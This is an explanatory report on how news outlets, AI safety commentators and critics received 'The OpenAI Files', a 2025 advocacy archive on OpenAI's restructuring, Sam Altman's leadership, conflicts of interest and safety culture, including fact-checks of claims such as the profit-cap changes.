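# How the press, AI safety commentators and critics received the OpenAI Files

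## What the OpenAI Files are and how their authors presented them

*The OpenAI Files* is a website that collects documented concerns about OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Two American advocacy nonprofits, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published it on 18 June 2025. It draws on legal complaints, corporate disclosures, open letters, social media posts and press reports, most of them already public, and arranges the material by subject. Its authors described it as the "most comprehensive collection to date" of concerns about the company's governance, its leaders' integrity and its culture.

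The archive appeared during a fight over OpenAI's legal form. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and by June 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a more conventional company. The authors' main demands concern that change. Of the two groups behind the archive, one had campaigned about AI and the other about large technology companies in general.

### The two publishers

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project in early 2024 and is its executive director. Johnston previously worked at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, two organisations in the animal welfare movement, and discussed using that movement's watchdog tactics on AI companies in *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics*, a November 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast. According to the Midas Project's site, its staff and volunteers check whether companies follow their stated policies,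 publish the gaps they find, and press publicly for correction, with help from employees, customers and allied groups, until the company adopts the missing safeguards. Most of the campaigners are unpaid. The name refers to King Midas, whose touch turned his food and family to gold. The AI researcher Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have used the story to illustrate the danger of giving a powerful system a badly specified goal.

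Johnston described the group's first months in a late-2024 appeal for donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. Johnston was then the only full-time employee, and the group had operated since the summer on less than $25,000. It had campaigned for an AI coding startup to test for dangerous capabilities, co-led a petition about OpenAI's "slow abandonment" of its safety and nonprofit mission, joined a campaign about political deepfakes, and built a tool for monitoring changes in AI companies' safety practices. Johnston thought the startup campaign had been too weak, though the company published an acceptable use policy in response. Johnston conceded that the group had no strong record of success in its main goal, getting AI companies to change how they govern themselves and evaluate risk, and guessed that companies would not take such campaigns seriously until the threat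 to their reputation grew large enough. The group also built the Seoul Tracker, which scores sixteen technology organisations on a pledge they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks.

The Tech Oversight Project is a more conventionally political Washington group. It launched in January 2022, planning to use "campaign-style" tactics to push competition bills aimed at the technology industry, according to Competition Policy International's *Tech Oversight Project Pushes For New Antitrust Legislation* (2022), and its organisers saw it as an answer to industry-funded groups such as NetChoice. On its *About Us* page, the group promises "research, rapid response, and aggressive media tactics" and singles out Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon.

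The Tech Oversight Project's executive director, Sacha Haworth, came from Democratic election campaigns. According to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), Haworth held posts at the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee and House Majority PAC, and ran paid media for the political group American Bridge 21st Century during the 2020 presidential race. Early in 2025, the Tech Oversight Project supported Gail Slater's nomination to head the Justice Department's antitrust division and attacked a NetChoice lawsuit against the Maryland Kids Code, a state law on children's safety online.

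### OpenAI's restructuring as it stood in June 2025

OpenAI's founding mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which could take outside investment but kept a legal duty to the mission. Investors could receive up to 100 times their stake, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, for instance by building AI that automated all human labour, in which case the excess was to go to the public.

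The nonprofit's board also controlled the company. In November 2023 it fired chief executive Sam Altman over concerns about his leadership and communication with the board. Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2025) recounts in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that employees revolted, Altman went briefly to Microsoft, and he was back in charge of OpenAI within about a week. Almost the entire board changed afterwards.

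In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to convert the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. The new company was to be independent of the nonprofit, but OpenAI dropped that provision on 5 May 2025. In a letter to employees quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman wrote that the nonprofit would stay in control and that the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SiliconANGLE (2025) identified nonprofit control as the one key difference between the old plan and the new one, which still included the conversion and the removal of the cap on investors' returns.

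OpenAI was in a hurry to restructure partly because of money. An investment round led by SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, required it to finish by the end of 2025, and an earlier round gave it two years. Tens of billions of dollars depended on those deadlines, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

Critics doubted that "control" would mean much under the May plan. Not For Private Gain, a group that had published letters against the restructuring, compared the existing safeguards with the proposed ones. Under the existing structure, OpenAI's leaders had a fiduciary duty to put the charitable purpose first, which the attorneys general could enforce. For the May plan, the group marked this safeguard "No by default" and the profit caps "No". The first entry rests on corporate law, which requires directors of a public benefit corporation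 to balance shareholders' interests against the public purpose. A nonprofit's power to replace those directors does not change their duties while they hold office.

The restructuring was not final when the archive came out. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* that either of the two attorneys general, who oversee charities in their states, could have blocked it. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, removing the profit caps. Its chair, Bret Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remained in control and held equity worth about $130 billion.

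### What the site holds

Hayden Field reported in The Verge, in *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*, that Johnston had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and had spent the last month turning it into a report. According to Field, the finished site has more than 50 pages and over 10,000 words. The authors say they used over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. The statements they feature on the home page had already been published elsewhere. Those by the former chief technology officer Mira Murati and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever come from *The Atlantic*, and the one by Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on the control of future, more capable AI, comes from a post on X.

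The authors sort their concerns into four areas, starting with restructuring. They object that OpenAI plans to remove the limit on investors' returns, that the nonprofit's board may lack the authority to hold the company to its mission, and that investors obtained these changes by making their money conditional on them. To show the shift, they print two OpenAI statements under the headings "Then" and "Now". In March 2019 the company wrote that it had designed its new subsidiary to put the mission "ahead of generating returns for investors". In December 2024 it wrote that a public benefit corporation must "balance shareholder interests, stakeholder interests, and a public benefit interest".

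The area on "CEO integrity" collects complaints about Altman from colleagues at OpenAI and at two earlier companies. Under transparency and safety, the home page gives the most space to the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. The OpenAI Files quotes a May 2024 Vox report that the agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. The same area covers safety evaluations that OpenAI allegedly rushed to meet release dates, and a group of insiders who complained to *The New York Times* in June 2024 about a "reckless" race for dominance.

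The fourth area is conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Files name three directors of the nonprofit, Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, who each run businesses that are customers of OpenAI or could gain from its commercial activity. Lovely later cited this finding in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. According to the Files, OpenAI had announced no recusals from the decision on restructuring. The Files also list companies in which Altman may have invested and that do, or might do, business with OpenAI, including Helion Energy, Retro Biosciences, Reddit and Stripe. As Field reported, the list of Altman's investments and the chart of OpenAI's corporate structure are the authors' "best guess".

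The site ends with three groups of recommendations, under the title "A Vision for Change". Those on responsible governance concern structures for careful decisions and risk management, those on ethical leadership concern vetting leaders for integrity and conflicts of interest, and those on shared benefits concern binding commitments to distribute the benefits of AI widely. Dmitriy Filonov, in *The OpenAI Files*, a summary for the financial site Oninvest, lists more specific requests: keep the nonprofit in control, build oversight systems, demand more accountability from managers, and investigate Altman again. According to the site, OpenAI has "a narrow window to reclaim its mission" and could one day meet the standards set out there, though "serious changes would need to be made".

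The two groups state at the foot of the home page that they made the archive with "complete editorial independence" and without money, direction or help from any competitor of OpenAI. They name Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Elon Musk. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and owns xAI, was then in litigation with OpenAI and opposed its restructuring. The statement covers only competitors. Other donors' support for the two groups later became a subject of dispute, and OpenAI subpoenaed some of its nonprofit critics, including the Midas Project.

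### Two descriptions on the same day

On the day of the release, Johnston told Field, "We're in an archival project here". Johnston said the aim was to show readers what OpenAI had been like and what it was like now, and to ask them "to draw their own conclusions". But Johnston also said the comparison was meant to show how the vision of the late 2010s differed from the company's behaviour in 2025.

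The two groups took a different tone in their joint press release of the same date, the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). They called the work "an investigative report" on a company that had grown from an idealistic nonprofit into "an unaccountable Big Tech giant". They wrote that the restructuring would weaken OpenAI's legal obligations and "put millions of Americans at risk". Haworth said that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members" and accused him of self-dealing and of declining to spend money on making the products safe. Haworth also said that lawmakers and regulators should treat OpenAI with the wariness they had learned to apply to other large technology companies. The groups called for "immediate action" to keep the profit caps, ensure that the mission comes first, and set up oversight strong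 enough to hold the company to its past commitments.

In the press release, Johnston made the legal argument that OpenAI's nonprofit structure creates "a fiduciary duty to humanity" and so an obligation to every reader. Johnston said that if the restructuring went ahead, each reader might lose "a slice of the future" they had been entitled to.

Under the label "Research report", The OpenAI Files presents dated quotations with links to the originals, so readers can check each one. Between the quotations, the authors add their own commentary, describing OpenAI's promises as having "repeatedly crumbled under the weight of market forces" and the restructuring as the "final unmasking" of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth.

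## How news outlets reported the release

AI reporters at The Verge and Fortune wrote about the archive within three days of its release, and both said that much of the material was already known. Field, at The Verge, wrote mostly about who stood to gain from OpenAI's success, while Nolan, at Fortune, wrote about Altman and safety. Shorter reports followed elsewhere, some about a two-word post by Elon Musk. A dozen or so articles and newsletters can't represent all the coverage, and they show what editors chose to publish rather than what readers believed.

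### The Verge and Fortune

Field's report is short and mostly describes the site. Its main example of personal gain is Altman's investment portfolio. Field named six companies in it, cautioning that the list was a guess, and said their dealings with OpenAI included partnerships, supply relationships and possible acquisition talks. The report quotes only Johnston, and OpenAI declined to comment. Field also wrote that The Verge and other outlets had frequently covered these matters as individual stories, so only their collection in one place was new.

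Nolan's Fortune article appeared on 20 June under a headline about "deep leadership concerns" and "safety failures". Nolan quoted nobody who had spoken to Fortune for the article. Its criticism of Altman comes from Murati, Sutskever, and Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who left OpenAI in 2020. Dario had been vice-president for research and Daniela vice-president for safety and policy. The two reportedly described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Leike complained about the company's safety culture.

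Nolan told Fortune's readers where each remark came from. Four of the five critics' remarks came from the work of one journalist, Karen Hao. Murati's and Sutskever's appear in her *Atlantic* article, and the Amodeis' in her book *Empire of AI*. The charge of abuse has some separate support in *The OpenAI Files*, which displays a December 2023 *Washington Post* report that senior employees called Altman psychologically abusive. Nolan also mentioned that Dario Amodei and Leike had gone to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. That is a reason to want other witnesses, though it doesn't make their accounts false.

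Neither article describes any attempt to verify a claim. This matters more for the portfolio and the corporate charts, which the OpenAI Files pieced together itself, than for the quotations. Other journalists had already reported the quotations, and Nolan named the original sources.

OpenAI declined to comment to Field and did not respond to Nolan, and none of the other June reports includes the company's answer to a specific charge. Its silence is weak evidence either way, since a company may ignore a report because it has no good reply or because replying would draw attention to old stories. As a result, though, the first articles contained the authors' account of OpenAI and no defence of the company.

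### Shorter and secondary reports

The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, covered more of the archive's subjects than either The Verge or Fortune. Its article, *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures*, goes through all four areas of concern, including an allegation that OpenAI never gave a safety team the resources it had promised. It also reports that OpenAI changed its profit cap to allow the limit to rise by 20% a year, before planning to abolish it. At that rate, a cap doubles about every four years and is nearly a hundred times higher after 25, so it would have become much less restrictive even if OpenAI had kept it.

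The Express Tribune article is less reliable in its details. It misspells the first name of OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, and ends with a quotation that does not match the archive. The OpenAI Files says that OpenAI's promises had crumbled and that the company had a "narrow window" to reclaim its mission. In the article's version, OpenAI itself has "crumbled under market pressures" and has "a small window of opportunity". Changes like these can come from translating a text into another language and back, but the article does not indicate where its wording came from.

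*OpenAI Files Reveal Power Struggles, Investor Pressure, and Broken Promises* (2025), an unsigned article from the Indian outlet Republic World, consists mostly of a summary of the site by ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product. The writer noted that the site had more than 10,000 words and asked ChatGPT to "decode" it. The summary was not soft on OpenAI. It covered the profit caps, the departure agreements and the insiders' warnings, and it used the phrase "lifetime gag orders".

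But the summary contained errors. Leike had written, in a line quoted on the archive's home page, that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Republic World changed this to "OpenAI prioritises flashy products over safety" and printed it as a direct quotation from him. It also left out the closing quotation mark after Murati's remark, so her quotation appears to include a phrase about "claims of abuse and chaos" that is not part of it. The summary said investors "can now make unlimited money", as if the restructuring were finished, but the profit caps stayed in place until October.

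The Chinese-language financial site 鉅亨網 (Anue) listed the same six companies as Field, in the same order, which suggests that its writer worked at least partly from The Verge. Anue said the archive had exposed a high degree of overlap between Altman's portfolio and OpenAI's business partnerships, but did not repeat in that sentence Field's caution that the portfolio was a guess. Unlike The Verge and Fortune, Anue also reported that supporters of the for-profit model think OpenAI needs financial flexibility to speed up technical breakthroughs.

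Musk prompted further coverage on 19 June by posting "Scam Altman" in reply to a widely shared thread about the archive by the podcast host Rob Wiblin. Two outlets ran articles about the post, separate from their summaries of the archive. Republic World's *Elon Musk Slams Sam Altman Over Explosive ‘OpenAI Files’* described what the site contained and noted that OpenAI had not responded to the archive or to Musk. The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk reignites feud with Sam Altman after OpenAI controversy surfaces* described the archive in one sentence, then discussed the two men's views on cryptocurrency, mentioning Tesla's Bitcoin holdings and Musk's endorsements of Dogecoin.

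Neither article mentioned that Musk owned a competitor, xAI, or that he was in litigation with OpenAI. The OpenAI Files stated explicitly that the project had no support from Musk, and Field had reported this. Readers who first learned of the archive from the Musk stories would have seen it as part of a feud between two billionaires, without the facts they needed to discount what Musk said about the other.

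### From "public information" to "leaked docs"

Reporters also disagreed about what kind of material the archive held. Field wrote that Johnston had spent about a year collecting "public information", and Nolan wrote that media outlets had already shared much of it. A one-paragraph item on the AI news site The Decoder, *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development*, described a website that "compiles internal documents and criticism". Some newsletters called the material leaked. AI Exec's *The truth behind OpenAI* carried the subtitle "Leaked docs reveal everything", and Creators AI and Aqel (2025), in *Can OpenAI Still Be Trusted?*, told subscribers that the report was full of "leaked docs", contracts, testimonies and "public receipts".

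These descriptions are misleading, but they have some basis because some of the material was originally confidential. The Vox journalist whom the archive quotes on the departure agreements wrote of having "seen" one of these secret documents, though that report was a year old by June 2025. The word "leaked" fairly describes how such material first came out, but it is wrong for what happened on 18 June, since neither Field nor Nolan reported any new leak.

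The publishers' wording left room for the mistake. *The OpenAI Files* opens with a sentence about "documented concerns", which both Field and Nolan quoted. The same sentence appears at the foot of the page with the phrase "publicly documented concerns". The page also says that the Midas Project had collected "hundreds of OpenAI documents", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean internal company papers. In their press release, the two groups called the work an investigation. The Express Tribune then wrote of a "year-long investigation", which sounds much more like original reporting than a year of collecting public information.

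Some outlets also lost track of who had written the archive. Ryan Daws's trade-press article of 19 June, *The OpenAI Files*, had the subtitle "Ex-staff claim profit greed betraying AI safety". TAO Daily republished it with the subtitle as its title, and that version still describes the report as "assembling voices of concerned ex-staff", which is a fair description of part of it. iAfrica wrote that "ex-staffers say" this in a report titled "The OpenAI Files", and quoted a former OpenAI researcher, Carroll Wainwright, on the nonprofit structure "being abandoned". The change affects how much weight a reader would give the archive, which is a selection of witnesses' statements compiled by two groups that wanted to change OpenAI's plans, not a joint statement by the witnesses.

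Few reporters explained what those groups were. The Verge, Fortune, the Express Tribune and Republic World all called them "watchdogs", and none of the four mentioned that the Tech Oversight Project campaigns for the regulation of large technology companies. Dmitriy Filonov's summary for Oninvest, also titled *The OpenAI Files*, did at least begin by asking who the authors were, because the site had appeared amid news that relations between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, were close to a crisis.

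### Which findings the press repeated

The table compares five general reports on the archive, all from June 2025, and leaves out the stories about Musk. "Brief" means a passing or general mention.

| Subject | Field | Nolan | The Decoder | The Express Tribune | Republic World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's conduct as a leader | No | Main subject | Brief | Yes | Yes |
| Safety neglected for products | Brief | Main subject | Brief | Yes | Yes |
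| Financial interests of Altman or directors | Main subject | No | No | Yes | No |
| Removal of the profit caps | No | Brief | No | Yes | Yes |
| Departure agreements | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nonprofit's loss of legal authority | No | No | No | No | Yes |

News outlets wrote most often about Altman and safety. In the Tech Oversight Project's press release, however, the first list of findings is entirely about the restructuring, and Altman's name appears only in Haworth's quoted statement. The archive's home page may have influenced the coverage more than the press release did, because it prominently displays the remarks by Murati, Sutskever and Leike, and a remark about whose finger should be on the button is much easier to quote than a point of corporate law.

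The archive's legal argument, that the nonprofit could keep nominal control but lack real authority, received little coverage. Nolan described the May plan as a public benefit corporation "controlled by the nonprofit" and did not mention the objection. The Express Tribune called the May announcement a "reversal" and "a recommitment to non-profit governance". The OpenAI Files disputed that reading, which is close to OpenAI's own account. Of the five reports, only ChatGPT's summary in Republic World told readers that the new structure would weaken the legal duty to put humanity first, and it wrongly described the change as already in force. Readers of the other four could have concluded that the question of control was settled, although the attorneys general had not yet decided whether to allow the plan.

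The departure agreements are a more surprising omission, because they take up so much of the home page and the threat to employees' equity is easy to explain. Field and Nolan may have considered them old news, although Nolan used Leike's post, which is from the same week in May 2024 as the Vox report.

### The archive and the Midas Project in later reporting

When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, NBC News's Jared Perlo and Jiachuan Wu wrote that the company had simplified a "complex ownership web", and they linked those words to the archive's page on restructuring. NBC used the archive as a reference on how OpenAI had been organised. The article text, partly preserved in Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Completes Corporate Restructuring*, gives no other description of the link, so readers had to follow it to learn who had compiled the archive.

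Fortune continued to cover the Midas Project. It quoted Johnston that same month on OpenAI's subpoenas, and in February 2026 Nolan (2026) reported the group's claim that OpenAI had broken a new California safety law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. This time OpenAI disputed the accusation. Fortune then changed the headline to make that clear and moved the company's statement that it believed it was complying higher in the article.

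The Midas Project made a similar accusation in September 2026, which Nolan and Forlini (2026) covered in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. California's law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In its framework, published that May, OpenAI committed to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of human control. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not done so for any major release since, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, remained the basis of its approach to serious risks. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework did not cover loss of control.

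Nolan and Forlini reported as fact that the models' system cards, the documents in which OpenAI describes its safety tests, had no section for any of the four categories and did not mention the tiers. Whether the omission broke the law was still in dispute, but a reporter could confirm the omission by reading three documents. Most of the archive's charges against Altman were much harder to check because they depended on what colleagues said had happened in private.

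## What AI safety commentators drew from the archive

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wrote the widely shared thread that prompted Musk's "Scam Altman" post. He called the site a "huge repository of information about OpenAI and Altman" and introduced a numbered list of allegations with the words "Here's what Claude highlighted to me". Claude is Anthropic's chatbot, so the list was a chatbot's selection from material that two advocacy groups had already selected.

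The list has sixteen items. Twelve are mainly about Altman: his earlier jobs, his investments, what he told the board and what colleagues thought of him. The other four concern the profit cap, a 2023 security breach that OpenAI allegedly did not report for over a year, agreements in which employees gave up their right to whistleblower compensation, and OpenAI's lobbying on AI regulation. Wiblin said he had skipped the restructuring because he had written about it before, but added that "in a way that's really the bigger issue". Apart from the item on the profit cap, readers learned little about the restructuring, which the archive's publishers wanted to stop above all.

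Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with OpenAI, and two of Anthropic's founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, appear in the list as critics of Altman. This could have biased the selection, but there is little sign that it did. Nolan picked out the same remarks for Fortune, and OpenAI's own ChatGPT produced a harsh summary of the archive for Republic World. Wiblin also told readers that he had used Claude, so they could take the possible bias into account.

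Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reprinted the list that June and sent readers to the site for more. He thought the archive was mostly a compilation of horrible old revelations, useful to people who had missed some or wanted to show them to a friend. He wrote that a few details about Altman were new "even to me" but did not substantially change the picture. His assessment is good evidence that little in the archive was new, because he had followed OpenAI closely and had no reason to play down material that made Altman look bad. He reprinted the list without testing each item, so his post is much weaker evidence that the allegations were true.

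Mowshowitz already distrusted Altman. In the same newsletter, while discussing a podcast appearance, he described Altman as "capable of outright lying". One commenter he reprinted joked that the AI world was "in large part a list of people who don't trust Sam Altman". Commentators like these mostly distrusted OpenAI before June 2025, so their approval of the archive shows little about how someone with no opinion of the company would react to it.

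Three of the most repeated claims in Wiblin's list can be followed back towards their sources.

### Altman as chairman of Y Combinator

The first accusation on the list is that Altman for years named himself as chairman of Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran before OpenAI, in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The list describes this as "a total fabrication (?!)".

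Y Combinator first announced the chairman title on its official blog on 8 March 2019, saying that Altman would step down as president and stay on as chairman, as Jyotis (2019) reported in *Sam Altman Will Be No Longer The President Of Y Combinator*. According to the passages Wiblin quoted, Altman published the announcement before the firm's partners had agreed to it. They never agreed, and the announcement later disappeared from the post.

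Two years later, in March 2021, AltC Acquisition filed with the SEC to raise up to $1 billion. AltC was a blank-cheque company, a shell that raises money from the public to merge with a private business. Renaissance Capital (2021) described Altman at the time of the filing as "Chairman and former President of Y Combinator". His biography in AltC's prospectus, reproduced in SPACInsider's *AltC Acquisition Corp*, also states that he "currently serves as the Chairman of the board of directors of Y Combinator".

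At least one filing gives Altman the title of chairman, which may have been false. The claim that he never held the post depends on the account of what the partners decided. The charge of fabrication also requires that he knew the line was wrong. Lawyers often draft such biographies, and one who relied on the 2019 announcement would have written much the same sentence. "Total fabrication" is too strong for a title that Y Combinator had once announced. But Altman was better placed than any lawyer to know whether he was chairman, and he had good reason to read his biography in the prospectus, which named him as a future director of AltC.

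According to Filonov's summary for Oninvest, the archive also alleged that Y Combinator had forced Altman out. Paul Graham, the firm's co-founder, disputed a later New Yorker account of the departure. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI #16* that Graham had misdescribed the article and had not contradicted it. Graham may not be a neutral witness, since Y Combinator holds a stake in OpenAI. The technology writer John Gruber (2026) raised that stake when discussing Graham's part in the article. None of this settles the separate question of the chairmanship.

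### "No equity in OpenAI"

According to the list, Altman told Congress that he had "no equity in OpenAI" although he held indirect stakes through funds run by Y Combinator and Sequoia, a venture capital firm. An investor in such a fund gains if OpenAI becomes more valuable, even though the fund owns the shares. Altman's statement could therefore have been literally true and still have misled anyone who took it to mean that he had no financial interest in the company.

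How much this matters depends on the size of each stake, which the list does not include. A small share of a large fund might have been worth very little to someone as rich as Altman. He had investments in more than 400 companies, worth about $2.8 billion in June 2024, according to Wikipedia's *Sam Altman*.

The simpler version of the claim was still circulating in August 2025, two months after the archive came out, when a headline listed on Fortune's *Sequoia Capital* page described Altman as a chief executive who "holds no equity" and earns $76,001 a year. Wiblin's list also included a rumour, labelled as such, that Altman might receive 7% of the restructured company, worth about $20 billion.

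Altman's other investments are a more serious concern than a small indirect holding in OpenAI, because he could profit from OpenAI's deals without owning any of the company. Wiblin's list includes two examples. Altman owned 7.5% of Reddit, and his net worth rose by $50 million when Reddit announced a partnership with OpenAI. He had also invested in the chip company Rain AI before OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. These examples don't show that Altman arranged either deal for his own benefit, but they explain why a board would want to keep him out of such decisions.

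Wiblin's list includes the charge that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and did not tell the board for years. According to Wikipedia, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, has maintained that Altman has been transparent about his investments. Taylor joined the board only after Altman was fired in November 2023, later than the period this charge covers, so he could not vouch from his own experience for what earlier directors knew.

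James Comer (2026), who chairs the House oversight committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026 about conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers, and asked for a briefing. The committee had not found any wrongdoing.

### A profit cap that rises by 20% a year

The list's second item is that OpenAI "quietly changed" its profit cap to rise by 20% a year, at which rate the cap "would exceed $100 trillion in 40 years". According to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, The Information and The Economist both reported the increases in 2023, before they were due to start in 2025. The post adds that OpenAI had not discussed or acknowledged them. "Quietly" therefore fairly describes how OpenAI behaved, though the press had reported the change two years before the archive appeared.

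Raising the cap by 20% a year for 40 years would multiply it by about 1,470. A $100 billion cap would grow to about $147 trillion. To pass $100 trillion in that time, the cap would have to start at at least about $68 billion.

Wiblin's list doesn't include the size of the initial investment, and the home page of *The OpenAI Files* gives the cap only as 100 times the investment. At that multiple, a cap of $68 billion corresponds to an investment of $680 million.

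The cap was also not 100 times the investment for every investor. In its 2019 announcement, which the forum post quotes, OpenAI set that limit for first-round investors and expected lower multiples in later rounds. It negotiated the cap with each investor, and in 2021 Altman said it was in "single digits now". It is unclear whether the 20% annual rise applied to these later investors. If it did, a cap of nine times the investment would have passed 100 times after 14 years.

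There was also a commercial reason to loosen the original cap. The archive listed OpenAI's value as $300 billion. An investor who bought in at a $3 billion valuation would already have had a paper gain of roughly a hundredfold, before dilution from later share issues, so the original cap might soon have started to limit what such investors could earn.

The $100 trillion figure is best read as an illustration of compound growth. OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, during the first year they were due to rise, so the increase had almost no time to take effect. Mowshowitz was wary of extrapolations on this scale. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he called a calculation that valued the company at $30.9 trillion "deeply silly", though he still thought most of the money OpenAI might ever make was in futures where its profits passed $1 trillion.

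Removing the profit caps mattered more than raising them. The Midas Project argued, in a statement that Mowshowitz quoted, that the "now-gutted profit caps" had already entitled the nonprofit to the vast majority of OpenAI's cash flows. In exchange, the nonprofit received 26% of the equity and a warrant for more shares that would take effect only if the company's value rose tenfold over 15 years. This argument is in some tension with the claim in Wiblin's list that the caps were going to rise by 20% a year. If they were, investors would have been entitled to more and more of the profits, and the nonprofit had less to lose in October 2025 than it would have had under fixed caps. The loss could still have been enormous, but its size depends on the terms of the 2023 change, which OpenAI had not explained.

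### What later reporting and the Musk trial added

The archive's account of Altman's firing came from published articles and books. In April 2026, The New Yorker published Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, an investigation based on some of the original documents. The reporters worked on it for a year and a half, interviewed more than a hundred people and spoke to Altman more than a dozen times.

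Wiblin's list mentioned a self-destructing PDF in which Sutskever gave the board dozens of examples of lying and other bad behaviour. Farrow and Marantz read the memos themselves. Sutskever and like-minded colleagues had gathered about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, with explanatory text, and he sent the final memos as disappearing messages. One memo begins with a list of things Sutskever said Altman consistently did, and the first is "Lying". In the memos, Sutskever accuses Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors and of deceiving them about safety procedures. The memos confirm that Sutskever made detailed charges at the time, which is stronger evidence than a remark remembered later.

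The archive does not prove the charges. In a passage Mowshowitz quoted, Farrow and Marantz wrote that neither Sutskever's memos nor a separate set of notes by Dario Amodei contained "a smoking gun". Many of the incidents were small, such as offering two people the same job or giving conflicting accounts of who would appear on a live stream. Mowshowitz thought they formed a clear pattern when added up. That is reasonable if the incidents come from separate witnesses, but some of them may not. Murati had supplied material for Sutskever's memos, so their remarks, which the archive displays as separate judgements, are partly connected. Murati told the reporters that everything she had shared was accurate and that she stood behind it.

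Altman also replied more fully than in any of the June 2025 coverage. According to people on a call after the firing, he answered the board's accusations of deception by saying, "I can't change my personality." A board member took this to mean that he would go on lying. Altman did not recall the exchange, but told Farrow and Marantz that he might have meant that he tried to be "a unifying force". He blamed much of the criticism on a tendency to avoid conflict, especially early in his career. Both explanations fit the accusation that he told different people different things, but they differ on whether he intended to deceive them.

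A written report might have helped settle this. The directors who had fired Altman demanded an outside investigation as a condition of leaving, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out. Farrow told The Verge, in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that the firm gave its findings only in oral briefings. OpenAI published only a press release of about 800 words. According to Wiblin's list, the review found "many instances" of Altman "saying different things to different people", but without a report, outsiders can't read that finding in context.

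The same investigation added figures to the archive's complaint that OpenAI had deprived a safety team of resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised the "superalignment" team, which Leike co-led, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%, according to the extracts in *OpenAI #16*. Researchers believed that the company was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

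Holden Karnofsky, a former director and Amodei's brother-in-law, objected to the creation of the capped-profit company because he thought it undervalued the nonprofit. Farrow and Marantz reported that notes from the time record him voting against it, but that OpenAI gave them minutes listing him as abstaining and said several employees remembered an abstention.

Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who lost their seats after the board fired Altman, said in a deposition that when the board previously considered Taylor for a seat, she had worried about his deference to Altman. Altman had texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to propose a new board on which "bret handles the investigation". Neither fact shows that Taylor handled the investigation badly, but both bear on whether it had the independent oversight that the departing directors had pressed for.

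Mowshowitz reacted to the article much as he had to the archive. He found it consistent with his own earlier reporting, with a handful of meaningful new details. He thought it was mostly fair but sometimes made ordinary events look suspicious. He did, however, judge Altman's account of the falling-out with Musk to be more accurate than Musk's.

Musk's lawsuit reached a jury a few weeks later. On 18 May 2026 the jurors found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had brought his claims too late. They did not rule on his allegation that OpenAI had put profit ahead of safety.

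## Criticism that the archive is selective, and the dispute over who funds it

Few critics have addressed the archive by name. None of the June 2025 reports quotes anyone who called it selective, and OpenAI did not respond to the archive's contents at the time. An anonymous commenter attacked the two groups' funding soon after the release, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, questioned the Midas Project's motives that October. Neither argued that the archive had left out evidence in OpenAI's favour, an objection that comes instead from reading the site.

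### What the archive leaves out

*The OpenAI Files* is a collection of concerns, and its home page does not mention the parts of OpenAI's work that even the company's critics admire. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and one of the people OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, wrote that the company publishes safety research "worthy of genuine praise". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called some of the company's work "great", including its research on monitoring how models reason. Both remarks appear among complaints about OpenAI in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*.

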